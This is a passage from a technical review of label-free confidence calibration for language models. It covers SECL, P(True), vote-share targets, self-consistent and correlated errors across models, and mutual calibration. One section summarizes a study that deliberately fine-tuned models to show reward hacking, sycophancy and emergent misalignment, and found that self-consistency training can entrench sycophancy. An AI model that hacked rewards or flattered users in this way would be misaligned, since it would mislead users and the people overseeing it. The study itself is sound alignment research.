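The quality of the target depends on where the distractors come from. In a variant of the experiment on Llama 3.2-3B, Hedna and colleagues replaced the 500 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions with free-text versions, for which the model has to write its own distractors. The multiple-choice options always include the right answer, but a list written by the model may not. The pooled ECE of normalized P(True) rose from 0.065 to 0.173. The other 1,500 questions were the same, so the increase of 0.108 came from a quarter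 of the stream. The ECE on that quarter must have been at least 4 × 0.108 − 0.089 = 0.34, where 0.089 is the ECE on the multiple-choice versions.

SECL still reached a pooled ECE of 0.047 in this variant. Because the target was that far off on a quarter of the questions, this result is probably also due in good part to cancellation.

### Question order and a longer stream

Because the weight changes accumulate, the order of the questions matters. Hedna and colleagues ran the same stream backwards, from TruthfulQA to GSM8K.

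| Model | ECE: stated | SECL, original order | SECL, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 |

With the dataset order reversed, SECL still beat the stated confidence everywhere, but its reduction in ECE on Llama 3.1-8B shrank from 63% to 16%. That model trained on 62.6% of the questions, up from 12.6%. The changes on individual datasets were larger. Phi's ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.283 to 0.068 when that dataset came last, while its ECE on MMLU rose from 0.054 to 0.213. On TruthfulQA, which now came first, Phi's ECE was 0.343, the same as the untrained model's, which suggests no training burst had started by then.

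Training in the original order made the ECE on ARC-Challenge worse for all four models. Hedna and colleagues attribute this to the sequence, since the three smaller models improved on ARC-Challenge in the reversed run. Llama 3.1-8B got worse in both orders, with its ECE rising from 0.108 to 0.198 in one and 0.234 in the other. Developers don't control the order in which users ask questions, so they have to expect results anywhere in this range.

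When the stream was doubled to 4,000 questions, ECE still fell on Llama 3.2-3B (0.190 → 0.051) and Gemma (0.276 → 0.086). On Phi, ECE rose from 0.192 to 0.259 and the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.260, while AUROC improved from 0.593 to 0.712. Hedna's thesis attributes Phi's higher ECE to too few training bursts. But too little training would have left the ECE near its starting point, and an AUROC gain of 0.12 means the confidences had changed a lot. The updates improved the ranking of Phi's confidences but moved their overall level in the wrong direction.

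### A vote share as the target

Hedna and colleagues also ran SECL on Llama 3.2-3B with the vote share over ten samples as the target, keeping everything else the same. The ECE was 0.432, compared with 0.050 for normalized P(True) and 0.170 for the untrained model. They conclude that vote shares are overconfident, because a model's most common answer usually takes more than 70% of its samples whether or not it is right, and that training passes this overconfidence on to the stated confidence.

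Their figures don't support that account. They argue that a model trained to match a target should end up with the target's ECE, and the vote share's ECE was 0.093. As a raw score, the vote share also beat normalized P(True) on two of the three measures.

| Llama 3.2-3B | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.510 | 0.576 |
| Normalized P(True), raw | 0.065 | 0.223 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
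| Vote share, raw | 0.093 | 0.211 | 0.728 | 0.624 |
| SECL trained on normalized P(True) | 0.050 | 0.241 | 0.587 | 0.577 |
| SECL trained on vote share | 0.432 | 0.470 | 0.443 | 0.564 |

Overconfidence alone cannot produce the last row either. The stated confidence cannot go above 0.95. If the trained model had given 0.95 to every answer, its ECE would have been 0.95 − 0.564 = 0.386 and its Brier score 0.395. Both reported values are higher, so a substantial number of its confidences must have been too low. Something went wrong in the training run that the target's calibration does not explain.

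A difference in which answers were graded may partly explain the result. The vote-share row has an accuracy of 0.624 and the others about 0.576, which suggests that it is based on the majority answer of the ten samples and the others on a single answer. This is an inference from the numbers that someone with the code could check. If it is right, the 0.093 error was measured on different answers from the ones SECL trained on, and whenever the single answer lost the vote, the model may have learned to give it the majority answer's vote share. The mismatch still seems too small to account for the result, because if the majority answer was right wherever the single answer was, it adds at most 0.048 to the target's error, for a total of about 0.14.

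The experiment is therefore weak evidence about votes as pseudo-labels in general, and it covers only one small model and one training procedure. Self-Calibration and BASC both lowered the ECE using vote shares as training targets. A fair comparison would score the same answer with both votes and self-evaluation, train on each signal with several random seeds, and publish the distribution of the resulting confidences.

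### Labels in a label-free method

The temperature τ differs between models. Hedna and colleagues say they fixed it after preliminary runs, and they report the ECE of normalized P(True) at five settings.

| Model | Stated confidence | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1.0 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.270 | 0.234 | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.120 |
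| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.255 | 0.215 | 0.180 | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.245 |

For each model, SECL used the temperature τ with the lowest ECE. Computing ECE requires an answer key, so this choice used correctness labels. The ECEs at the chosen temperatures are also identical to those in the main results, so the temperatures appear to have been tuned on the same 2,000 questions used for testing.

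How much this helped depends on which τ a developer would have picked without labels. At τ = 1.0, which divides each P(True) by the total, the normalized score has a lower ECE than the stated confidence on all four models. Its average ECE is 0.155, compared with 0.120 for the tuned values and 0.226 for the stated confidence. But the best setting for one model can make the target worse than the stated confidence on another. This happens when Llama 3.1-8B's best setting is used on Llama 3.2-3B (0.247 against 0.170) and when Llama 3.2-3B's is used on Llama 3.1-8B (0.234 against 0.225). A developer could not tell from the unlabelled data which of the two models needs sharpening.

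Hedna and colleagues also used labels to guide the length of the training bursts. On Llama 3.2-3B, bursts of 20 questions gave an ECE of 0.114 and bursts of 50 gave 0.050. The choice of models depended on labels too, since they selected four for which normalized P(True) had a lower ECE than the stated confidence.

A developer with enough labels to choose τ could use them more directly. Hedna and colleagues fitted a single temperature to the normalized score by cross-validation, with 1,600 labelled answers in each fit. The ECE was 0.029 on Llama 3.2-3B, 0.037 on Gemma, 0.059 on Phi and 0.108 on Llama 3.1-8B. This is lower than SECL's on every model except Llama 3.1-8B, and the AUROC is much better on all four. This method needs six model calls for each new question, while SECL averages between two and five.

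The SECL paper also reports fitting the temperature to the stated confidence, and lists as a drawback that this compresses Llama 3.2-3B's values into a range of 0.44 to 0.56. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.510, so it carried almost no information about which answers were right, and a calibrated version of it has to be nearly constant.

Qwen 2.5-3B, the control, had an ECE of 0.247 for stated confidence. Normalized P(True) was worse at every temperature tried, with a best ECE of 0.257. Hedna and colleagues write that SECL correctly produces no improvement here, but their table for Qwen lists only the stated confidence and the normalized scores, with no SECL run. The trained model ended up far from its target in the vote-share experiment, so we can't assume that training on Qwen would have been harmless.

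Hedna's thesis suggests running this comparison on any model in advance to see whether SECL will help. The comparison is between two ECEs, so it requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, a developer can see that the two scores differ but not which is better calibrated. Suppose a model states 0.90 on a group of answers and the normalized P(True) averages 0.50. If 55% of the answers are right, moving toward the target removes most of the error. If 88% are right, the same move makes a nearly accurate confidence much worse. In both cases the training loss falls as the stated confidence moves closer to the target.

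Hedna and colleagues cite a theorem by Kalai and colleagues (2025) as a reason to expect P(True) to be better calibrated than stated confidence. The theorem shows that a model's rate of wrong answers is at least about twice its error rate at telling valid answers from invalid ones. This doesn't establish better calibration, because the theorem bounds error rates, and a model can classify answers well while its probabilities are far too high. Before normalization, P(True) had a slightly lower ECE than stated confidence on Llama 3.2-3B (0.161 against 0.170) and on Phi (0.248 against 0.251), and a much higher one on Gemma (0.369 against 0.256). Most of the advantage that SECL exploits comes from the distractors and the tuned temperature.

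### How reliably models judge their own answers

Larger models can also judge their own answers poorly. *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025) asked several models to solve Indian riddles and then to say "Yes" or "No" to their own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most, 39.09%. It confirmed all of its right answers but rejected only 4.34% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 391 would be correctly labeled "Yes", 583 wrongly labeled "Yes" and 26 correctly labeled "No". A calibrator fitted to these labels would report an average confidence of 0.97 for answers that are right 39% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA-4-Maverick showed the same pattern.

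The verdict is a hard label, but the probability behind it may still rank answers usefully. For Llama 3.2-3B, raw P(True) had an AUROC of 0.673, even though its ECE was almost as bad as that of the stated confidence. However, this ranking is not always better than one based on the likelihood the model gave each answer when writing it, which a developer can get without asking the model to judge. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses this comparison as the test for self-evaluation. In Ni and colleagues' measurements above, P(True) passed narrowly on mathematics and failed on factual questions.

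*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* also cites recent studies in which the reliability of elicited confidence depends heavily on the prompt and on how the score is extracted. The methods covered here differ on both points. Huang and colleagues used the probability of "Yes" alone, while Wang and Stengel-Eskin divided it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". According to Hedna's thesis, SECL's prompt shows the model its own reasoning and, when it normalizes, also a list of the candidate answers. P(True) scores from these set-ups are not interchangeable, and a developer who changes the prompt has to check the calibration again.

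*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no sign that a model has information about the correctness of its own answers that other judges lack. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to MMLU questions were correct, each for its own answers and for the other model's. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at predicting the correctness of both models' answers. The stronger model's knowledge of the subject mattered more than having written the answer. In a second setting, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness. Both predictors learned from correctness labels, so the result applies only indirectly to the P(True) of a model without such training.

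## Wrong answers that samples and models share

A wrong answer that a model gives every time wins a majority vote, and it often passes the model's own evaluation too. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They measured how common such errors are and how well existing methods detect them.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan and colleagues start with the answer a model gives when it picks the most likely token at every step. If that answer is wrong, they sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5 and compare them by meaning, as BASC does for factual questions. They call the error self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. A higher temperature would make some self-consistent errors inconsistent.

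Researchers counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models on SciQ and TriviaQA questions. Five models were from the Qwen2.5 family and four from the Llama family, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the errors. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a large one gets 20 wrong, and each makes 10 self-consistent errors. Labels based on agreement would mark at least a quarter of the small model's wrong answers as correct, and at least half of the large model's.

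*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* gives rates for harder questions. Each student in a graduate computer science course wrote prompts for a set of GPQA questions and ran them 50 times per question on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The study counts a model as confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agree and at most 30% are right. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked them, compared with 8–15% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and 9% for the smallest model, nano. GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as mini, so the difference between them comes from GPT-4.1's greater consistency. Some of these questions appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled, which inflates all the rates.

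Part of this consistency has little to do with the subject of the question. When the study shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Developers who collect votes on multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples, so that a preference for a position does not count as agreement. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for the wording of an option. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Its choices were still very uneven when Bradley gave it only the options.

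Smaller models have the same problem on GPQA. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 questions. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least. Voting over 64 samples made a right answer less likely on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

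The probability of the final answer letter was not a useful sign of error either. When one of Qwen's samples differed from the most common answer, the letter it chose was a median of at least 700 million times as probable as the next one. By that point the model has written out its reasoning, and the letter follows from it. This ratio was somewhat larger for right answers across questions, but it did not separate right samples from wrong ones within a question.

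### Following one wrong answer to its confidence

Suppose a small model answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia. The scores below are invented. The calibrator is the one from the example with 1,000 answers, and it reports 0.95 for any answer with a high raw score.

| Step | Result for "Sydney" |
|---|---|
| Token probability, used as the raw score | 0.93, which is in the high group |
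| Sixteen answers | All "Sydney" |
| Label from the majority vote | 1 |
| Label from one match between two answers, as in BASC | 1 |
| P(True) | 0.85, so the verdict "True" gives the label 1 |
| Soft vote share, as in Self-Calibration | 1.00 |
| Calibrated confidence | 0.95 |

None of these steps uses the fact that the capital is Canberra.

The false label also raises the confidence of other answers. In the earlier example, 90 of the 600 high-score answers were wrong but matched the vote. If their labels had been 0, the calibrator would have assigned the whole group a confidence of 480/600 = 0.80, close to the group's accuracy of 0.81.

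Comparing the answer with distractors, as SECL does, could lower the confidence. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a P(True) of 0.85. If it gives "Canberra" 0.70 and three other cities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the normalized score for "Sydney" is 0.85/1.75 = 0.49. If it gives "Canberra" only 0.10, the score is 0.85/1.15 = 0.74. How much the comparison helps depends on how highly the model rates the right answer when it sees it.

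### Four detection methods and a cross-model probe

Tan and colleagues tested whether other signals can separate self-consistent errors from right answers. For each of four models and two datasets, they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other.

Besides token probability and P(True), they tried semantic entropy, which groups ten samples by meaning and measures how evenly the samples spread over the groups. It is zero when all ten samples have the same meaning. They also used correctness labels to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activations.

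The table averages their AUROC figures over the eight combinations of model and dataset. The probe appears twice, once trained on the test dataset and once on the other one.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
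| Cross-model probe, same dataset | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Cross-model probe, other dataset | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy collapses on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These are the errors on which 15 samples agreed, so ten samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree too. Right answers sometimes vary, so the wrong ones look slightly more certain and the AUROC drops below 0.5. The other declines are empirical findings. P(True) still ranks a right answer above a self-consistent error about two times in three, so self-evaluation retains some information that votes lack here.

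The cross-model probe adds a verifier, a second language model that reads the question and the first model's answer. A probe trained on the verifier's activations gives a second error score, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. This takes one pass through the verifier and no extra sampling.

Much of the gain seems to come from the verifier's size. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a verifier with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model family. With Llama-3.1-70B it rose to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B it was 0.869, and the best combination gave no weight to Qwen2.5-7B's own activations. Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family, but at the larger size, switching families added only 0.01.

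The probes and the weighting both need correctness labels, so this method cannot replace a pseudo-label. But it shows that a second model contains information about errors the first model repeats every time.

### Whether other models make the same mistakes

Tan and colleagues chose this approach because self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This suggests that a vote among several models would catch most self-consistent errors.

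The 9.6% figure is low partly because Llama-3.1-70B is a much larger model and probably gets many of these questions right. The figure also leaves out cases where it gives the same wrong answer in most samples but not all. Votes across models also depend on how often two models agree when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that such agreement is common.

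Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the figures were 42% and 13%. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions, and the models' deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated.

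When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. In the Helm regression, the estimated rate for two models from different companies is 60% if both have average accuracy, 74% if both are one standard deviation above average, and 52% if both are one below. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points.

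One likely reason is that accurate models fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Bradley found evidence for both when he compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All of the models missed 160 questions. On those, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from 23%, about what chance would give, to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of these the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

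Every pair of models in Bradley's comparison agreed on wrong answers more than chance predicts, by 3 standard deviations for the least similar pair and 13 at the median. Standard deviations measure how sure we can be that the overlap exists, and the size they imply is smaller than in other data. The median pair had about 4,600 questions that both models missed, so 13 standard deviations is only about 6 percentage points above chance. Kim and colleagues found about 30 points on a similar set of questions. Bradley's results on his 160 hardest questions imply that two models agree at least 42% of the time, which is much closer to Kim and colleagues' result, although every model missed these questions. His standard deviations may therefore understate the overlap.

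Models also share mistakes in specialised fields. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and the Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option in 67% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 71% for Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for Opus 4.7, against 27–38% expected from how often each option attracted wrong answers. Each rate is based on only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Opus could be chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%. The best single model, which can't be identified without the answer key, was right on 90.5%.

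Outside multiple choice, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasts are a poor test of shared mistakes, though, because some of every error comes from chance in the event itself. Even two perfect forecasters would have identical errors, since they would give the same probabilities.

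### An agreement label from two models

Suppose two models each get 20% of a set of four-choice questions wrong, and a developer labels the first model's answer 1 if the second model's answer matches. The table's left column assumes that the errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. The right column assumes that both models are wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The 60% is the average from Helm, and the other inputs are invented.

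| Share of all questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Same wrong answer (false-positive label) | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| First right, second wrong (false-negative label) | 16% | 8% |
| First wrong, second right | 16% | 8% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Labelled 1 | 65.3% | 79.2% |
| First model's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Label bias | −14.7 points | −0.8 points |
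| Wrong answers among those labelled 1 | 2.0% | 9.1% |

Shared errors multiply the false-positive labels by more than five. They also halve the false-negative labels, because two models that fail on the same questions also succeed on the same questions. The false positives and false negatives nearly cancel, so the agreement rate of 79.2% is a good estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

Despite the cancellation, the confidence assigned to individual answers can be inaccurate. If the raw score separates answers that match from those that don't, the calibrator assigns a confidence of 1 to the matching answers, of which 90.9% are right, and 0 to the rest, of which 38.5% are right. With independent errors, 98.0% of the matching answers would be right. Someone who checks only the low-confidence answers would miss 36% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 7% if the errors were independent.

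Taking a majority vote over more models removes most false-negative labels on questions where a single model errs, but leaves the false positives on questions where most of the models choose the same wrong answer. The label bias then becomes positive, as it did with more samples from one model.

Kim and colleagues measured this bias in another form. They graded each model's answers by whether they matched those of a single judge model, then compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy measured against the answer key. The difference is the label bias averaged over all the questions. Grading by the judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where the judge had erred. The bias therefore depends on both models, and Kim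 and colleagues advise measuring it for each pair with true answers.

### What votes from other models still add

The label in the table is useful even with shared errors, because the first model is wrong on 20% of all questions but only 9.1% of those on which the second model agrees. If the second answer instead comes from the first model, and that model repeats every mistake, agreement filters out no errors.

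The difference between the two sources of votes can be expressed as an effective number of votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the standard formula

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of votes and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, however many votes there are.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between errors, for 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. For estimates from the same model, ρ was 0.91, so 30 of them were equivalent to 1.10 independent estimates. For estimates from different models, ρ was 0.59, and 30 were equivalent to 1.65. An audit of the answer key found possible errors in 5.5% of the questions, too few to explain most of the correlation.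 These equivalents come from a formula for averaging numerical estimates, so they are only a rough guide to votes. Still, most of the benefit of adding other models comes from the first one or two.

Choosing those models well can reduce the overlap, but the evidence on how to choose them is mixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. In the Fermi study, however, models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than others. Bradley's most independent model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the version before instruction tuning and the later Llama-3.1 version behaved like the rest.

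Choosing less accurate models lowers the correlation but usually adds errors. More accurate models make fewer errors, but agreement catches a smaller proportion of them. Suppose that two stronger models each get 10% of questions wrong, are both wrong on 7%, and give the same wrong answer in 74% of those cases, which is the regression's estimate for accurate models. The false-positive rate is then 5.2%, lower than the 7.2% above, but agreement labels 52% of the first model's mistakes as correct, up from 36%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) takes correlation into account when choosing a group of models. It treats each model's failure on a question as the result of a component shared by all the models and one specific to that model. The larger the shared component, the less an additional model contributes.

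Measuring shared errors directly requires an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a substitute that a developer could compute without one. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title. They then measured how much more a compression program shrinks two models' responses together than separately, since texts with similar patterns compress well together. From this they subtracted the gain that remained after randomly shuffling the characters.

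To test this measure, they had the 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they took every pairing of their answers in which at least one was wrong and calculated how often both were the same wrong answer. In four example pairs on GPQA Diamond, this rate ranged from 2% to 47%. The assumed models in the table above would score 7.2/28 = 26%, well within that range.

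Pairs of models whose writing patterns differed more shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The rank correlation between difference in writing patterns and shared errors averaged −0.22, and was −0.34 on GPQA Diamond. Shared errors, corrected for chance, were about half as common in the group of pairs with the most different writing patterns as in the group with the most similar (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors.

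The effect is modest and depends heavily on the adjustments. Without the correction for shuffled text, greater compression distance was associated with slightly more shared errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way improves a vote. A developer could use the measure to avoid the most similar pairs of models, but it does not estimate the false-positive rate that would carry over to a calibrator.

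### Training on labels the model made itself

Fine-tuning on self-generated labels can carry repeated errors into the model's answers as well as its confidences. Self-Calibration, for example, also trains the model to write solutions like those with a high soft vote share. A self-consistent error has a share of 1, so the model would learn to repeat it.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied a wider group of methods that train a model to agree with itself. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 altered models. They then trained these models with seven consistency methods and measured whether the misbehaviour increased.

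The outcome depended on the behaviour. The table shows how often the misbehaviour decreased with the five methods that train on labels generated by the model.

| Induced behaviour | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad advice) | 72% |
| Reward hacking (satisfying a test without doing the task) | 63% |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in the training data | 50% |
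| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces stable behaviours and weakens unstable ones. The sycophantic models answered in a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many different forms. They found that responses from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. Majority votes similarly remove scattered wrong answers and keep the ones that recur.

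In a control experiment without selection, training on the single most likely response to each prompt left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 percentage points). Choosing the most probable of three responses raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. The difference from the control was statistically significant only for a method that keeps a response when it agrees with the model's response in another format, which is close to using an agreement label. For reward hacking and emergent misalignment, the control reduced the misbehaviour about as often as the consistency methods did, so selection doesn't explain those decreases.

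The models' starting behaviour also mattered. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions (−0.2). Earlier studies had found that two of the seven methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to those studies starting from ordinary models, whose own responses were mostly not sycophantic and so made good training targets.

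The sycophancy test resembles self-evaluation. A user proposes a wrong greatest common divisor for two numbers and asks whether it is right, and a sycophantic model says yes. P(True) also depends on how a model responds to a proposed answer, although the answer is its own. Africa and Mani show that self-generated labels can strengthen a stable fault, but they induced every behaviour deliberately and did not measure confidence or calibration. Their results therefore do not show how often, or by how much, ordinary confidence training strengthens such faults.

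The risk to confidence is greatest when a developer repeats the process. The earlier model answers two-choice questions, 80% of them easy and 20% hard. Suppose a developer labels every question with the majority answer from 11 samples, trains the model until it gives each answer as often as that answer won the vote, and then repeats both steps. This is an extreme assumption, since real training would change the model less.

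| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on easy questions | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Right on hard questions | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 85% | 81% |
| Chance that two samples agree | 76% | 93% | 99% |

The first round of training raises accuracy by 5 points. After the second, most of that gain is gone, and two samples agree almost every time. A calibrator fitted to new agreement labels from this model would give an average confidence near 0.99, but only 81% of the answers are right.

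## Calibrating against a second model

The model at the end of the last example would report an average confidence near 0.99 while getting 81% of its answers right, and a developer could not detect the gap from its samples or its self-evaluations. A second source of confidence could make the gap visible. If a calibrated source gave the same answers an average confidence of 0.81, the developer would see, without grading any answers, that the two averages could not both be right.

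Several methods use an earlier version of the same model as this second source. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and then tune it to follow instructions. Tuning usually raises accuracy but worsens calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the research institute Ai2 had saved at successive stages of tuning. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the ECE was 14.9% after training on example answers and 25.1% after further training on human preferences. The base version of the closely related Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 9.5%.

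### Mutual calibration

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, used this observation to build a method with a guarantee. They call two sets of confidences mutually calibrated if some assignment of outcomes would make both calibrated at once. Two mutually calibrated models may still both be badly calibrated on the actual outcomes.

In their example, two models forecast whether an investment will double in value. The primary model, the one to be corrected, forecasts 10% on half of the occasions (group A) and 70% on the other half (group B). The reference model always forecasts 50% and is known to be calibrated. If the primary model were calibrated too, the investment would double on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40% of occasions. The reference model implies 50%, so the two models can't both be calibrated.

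The contradiction allows arbitrage, or riskless profit. A trader could buy tickets from the primary model that pay 1 if the investment doubles, at 0.10 in group A and 0.70 in group B. The trader could then sell them to the reference at 0.50. The tickets cost 0.40 on average, so the trader gains an average of 0.10 per ticket whatever happens, less the small margin needed for both sides to trade.

To remove the contradiction, Kong and colleagues change the primary model's forecasts as little as possible. The new forecasts must average 50%, and the smallest change, measured by squared distance, adds the same amount to both groups, giving 20% and 80%. This step is called a projection because it moves a point to the nearest point in a permitted set. The true rates in the two groups are still unknown, but they must average 50%. The table shows four possibilities.

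| True rate, groups A and B | Brier score, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.30 |

The Brier score falls by 0.01 in every row, the square of the 0.1 correction. The ECE falls only in the second row, so a guaranteed improvement in Brier score can come without better calibration in the usual sense.

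### The theorem and its assumption

Kong and colleagues prove the general result for any two models whose reports take finitely many values. If the reference is calibrated, the projection lowers the Brier score by at least δ whatever the true outcomes are, where δ is the average squared distance between the primary model's forecasts and the nearest forecasts compatible with the reference. This distance is positive exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. If they are mutually calibrated, no fixed transformation of the primary model's forecasts is guaranteed to improve them, because they might already be correct.

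The proof is geometric. The set of compatible forecasts is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and it contains the true rates if the reference is calibrated. Moving a point from outside a convex set to the nearest point inside brings it closer to every member. The squared distance to the true rates falls by at least the square of the distance moved. The Brier score is this squared distance plus a part that no transformation of the forecasts can change, so it falls by the same amount.

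When the reference is only roughly calibrated, the guarantee weakens to

gain ≥ A − B√ε

where A is the gain promised by a perfect reference, B grows with the size of the correction, and ε measures the reference's calibration error. The bound is strict. In the investment example it is positive only if the true overall rate is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. Direct calculation gives a more generous answer, because the projection lowers the Brier score there as long as the true rate is above 45%, halfway between the two models' averages. A constant reference therefore helps whenever its average is closer to the truth than the primary model's.

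Projection also differs from fitting a calibrator to the reference as a soft pseudo-label. Such a calibrator would learn the reference's average in each group, which is 50% in both, and discard all the information from the primary model. If the true rates are 20% and 80%, the calibrator raises the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.25, while projection lowers it to 0.16.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the calibrator assigned confidences of 0.95 and 0.55, averaging 0.79 across the answers, but only 68.6% of the answers were right. Suppose a calibrated reference assigned 0.686 to every answer. Unlike agreement labels alone, it would rule out both alternative worlds in that example, where overall accuracy was 79% and 21%. Projection would lower both confidences by 0.104, to 0.85 and 0.45, which would reduce the ECE against the truth from 0.104 to 0.043 and the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.194.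 Some error would remain because a constant reference supplies only the overall accuracy, not how the errors divide between the two groups.

### A model as its own reference

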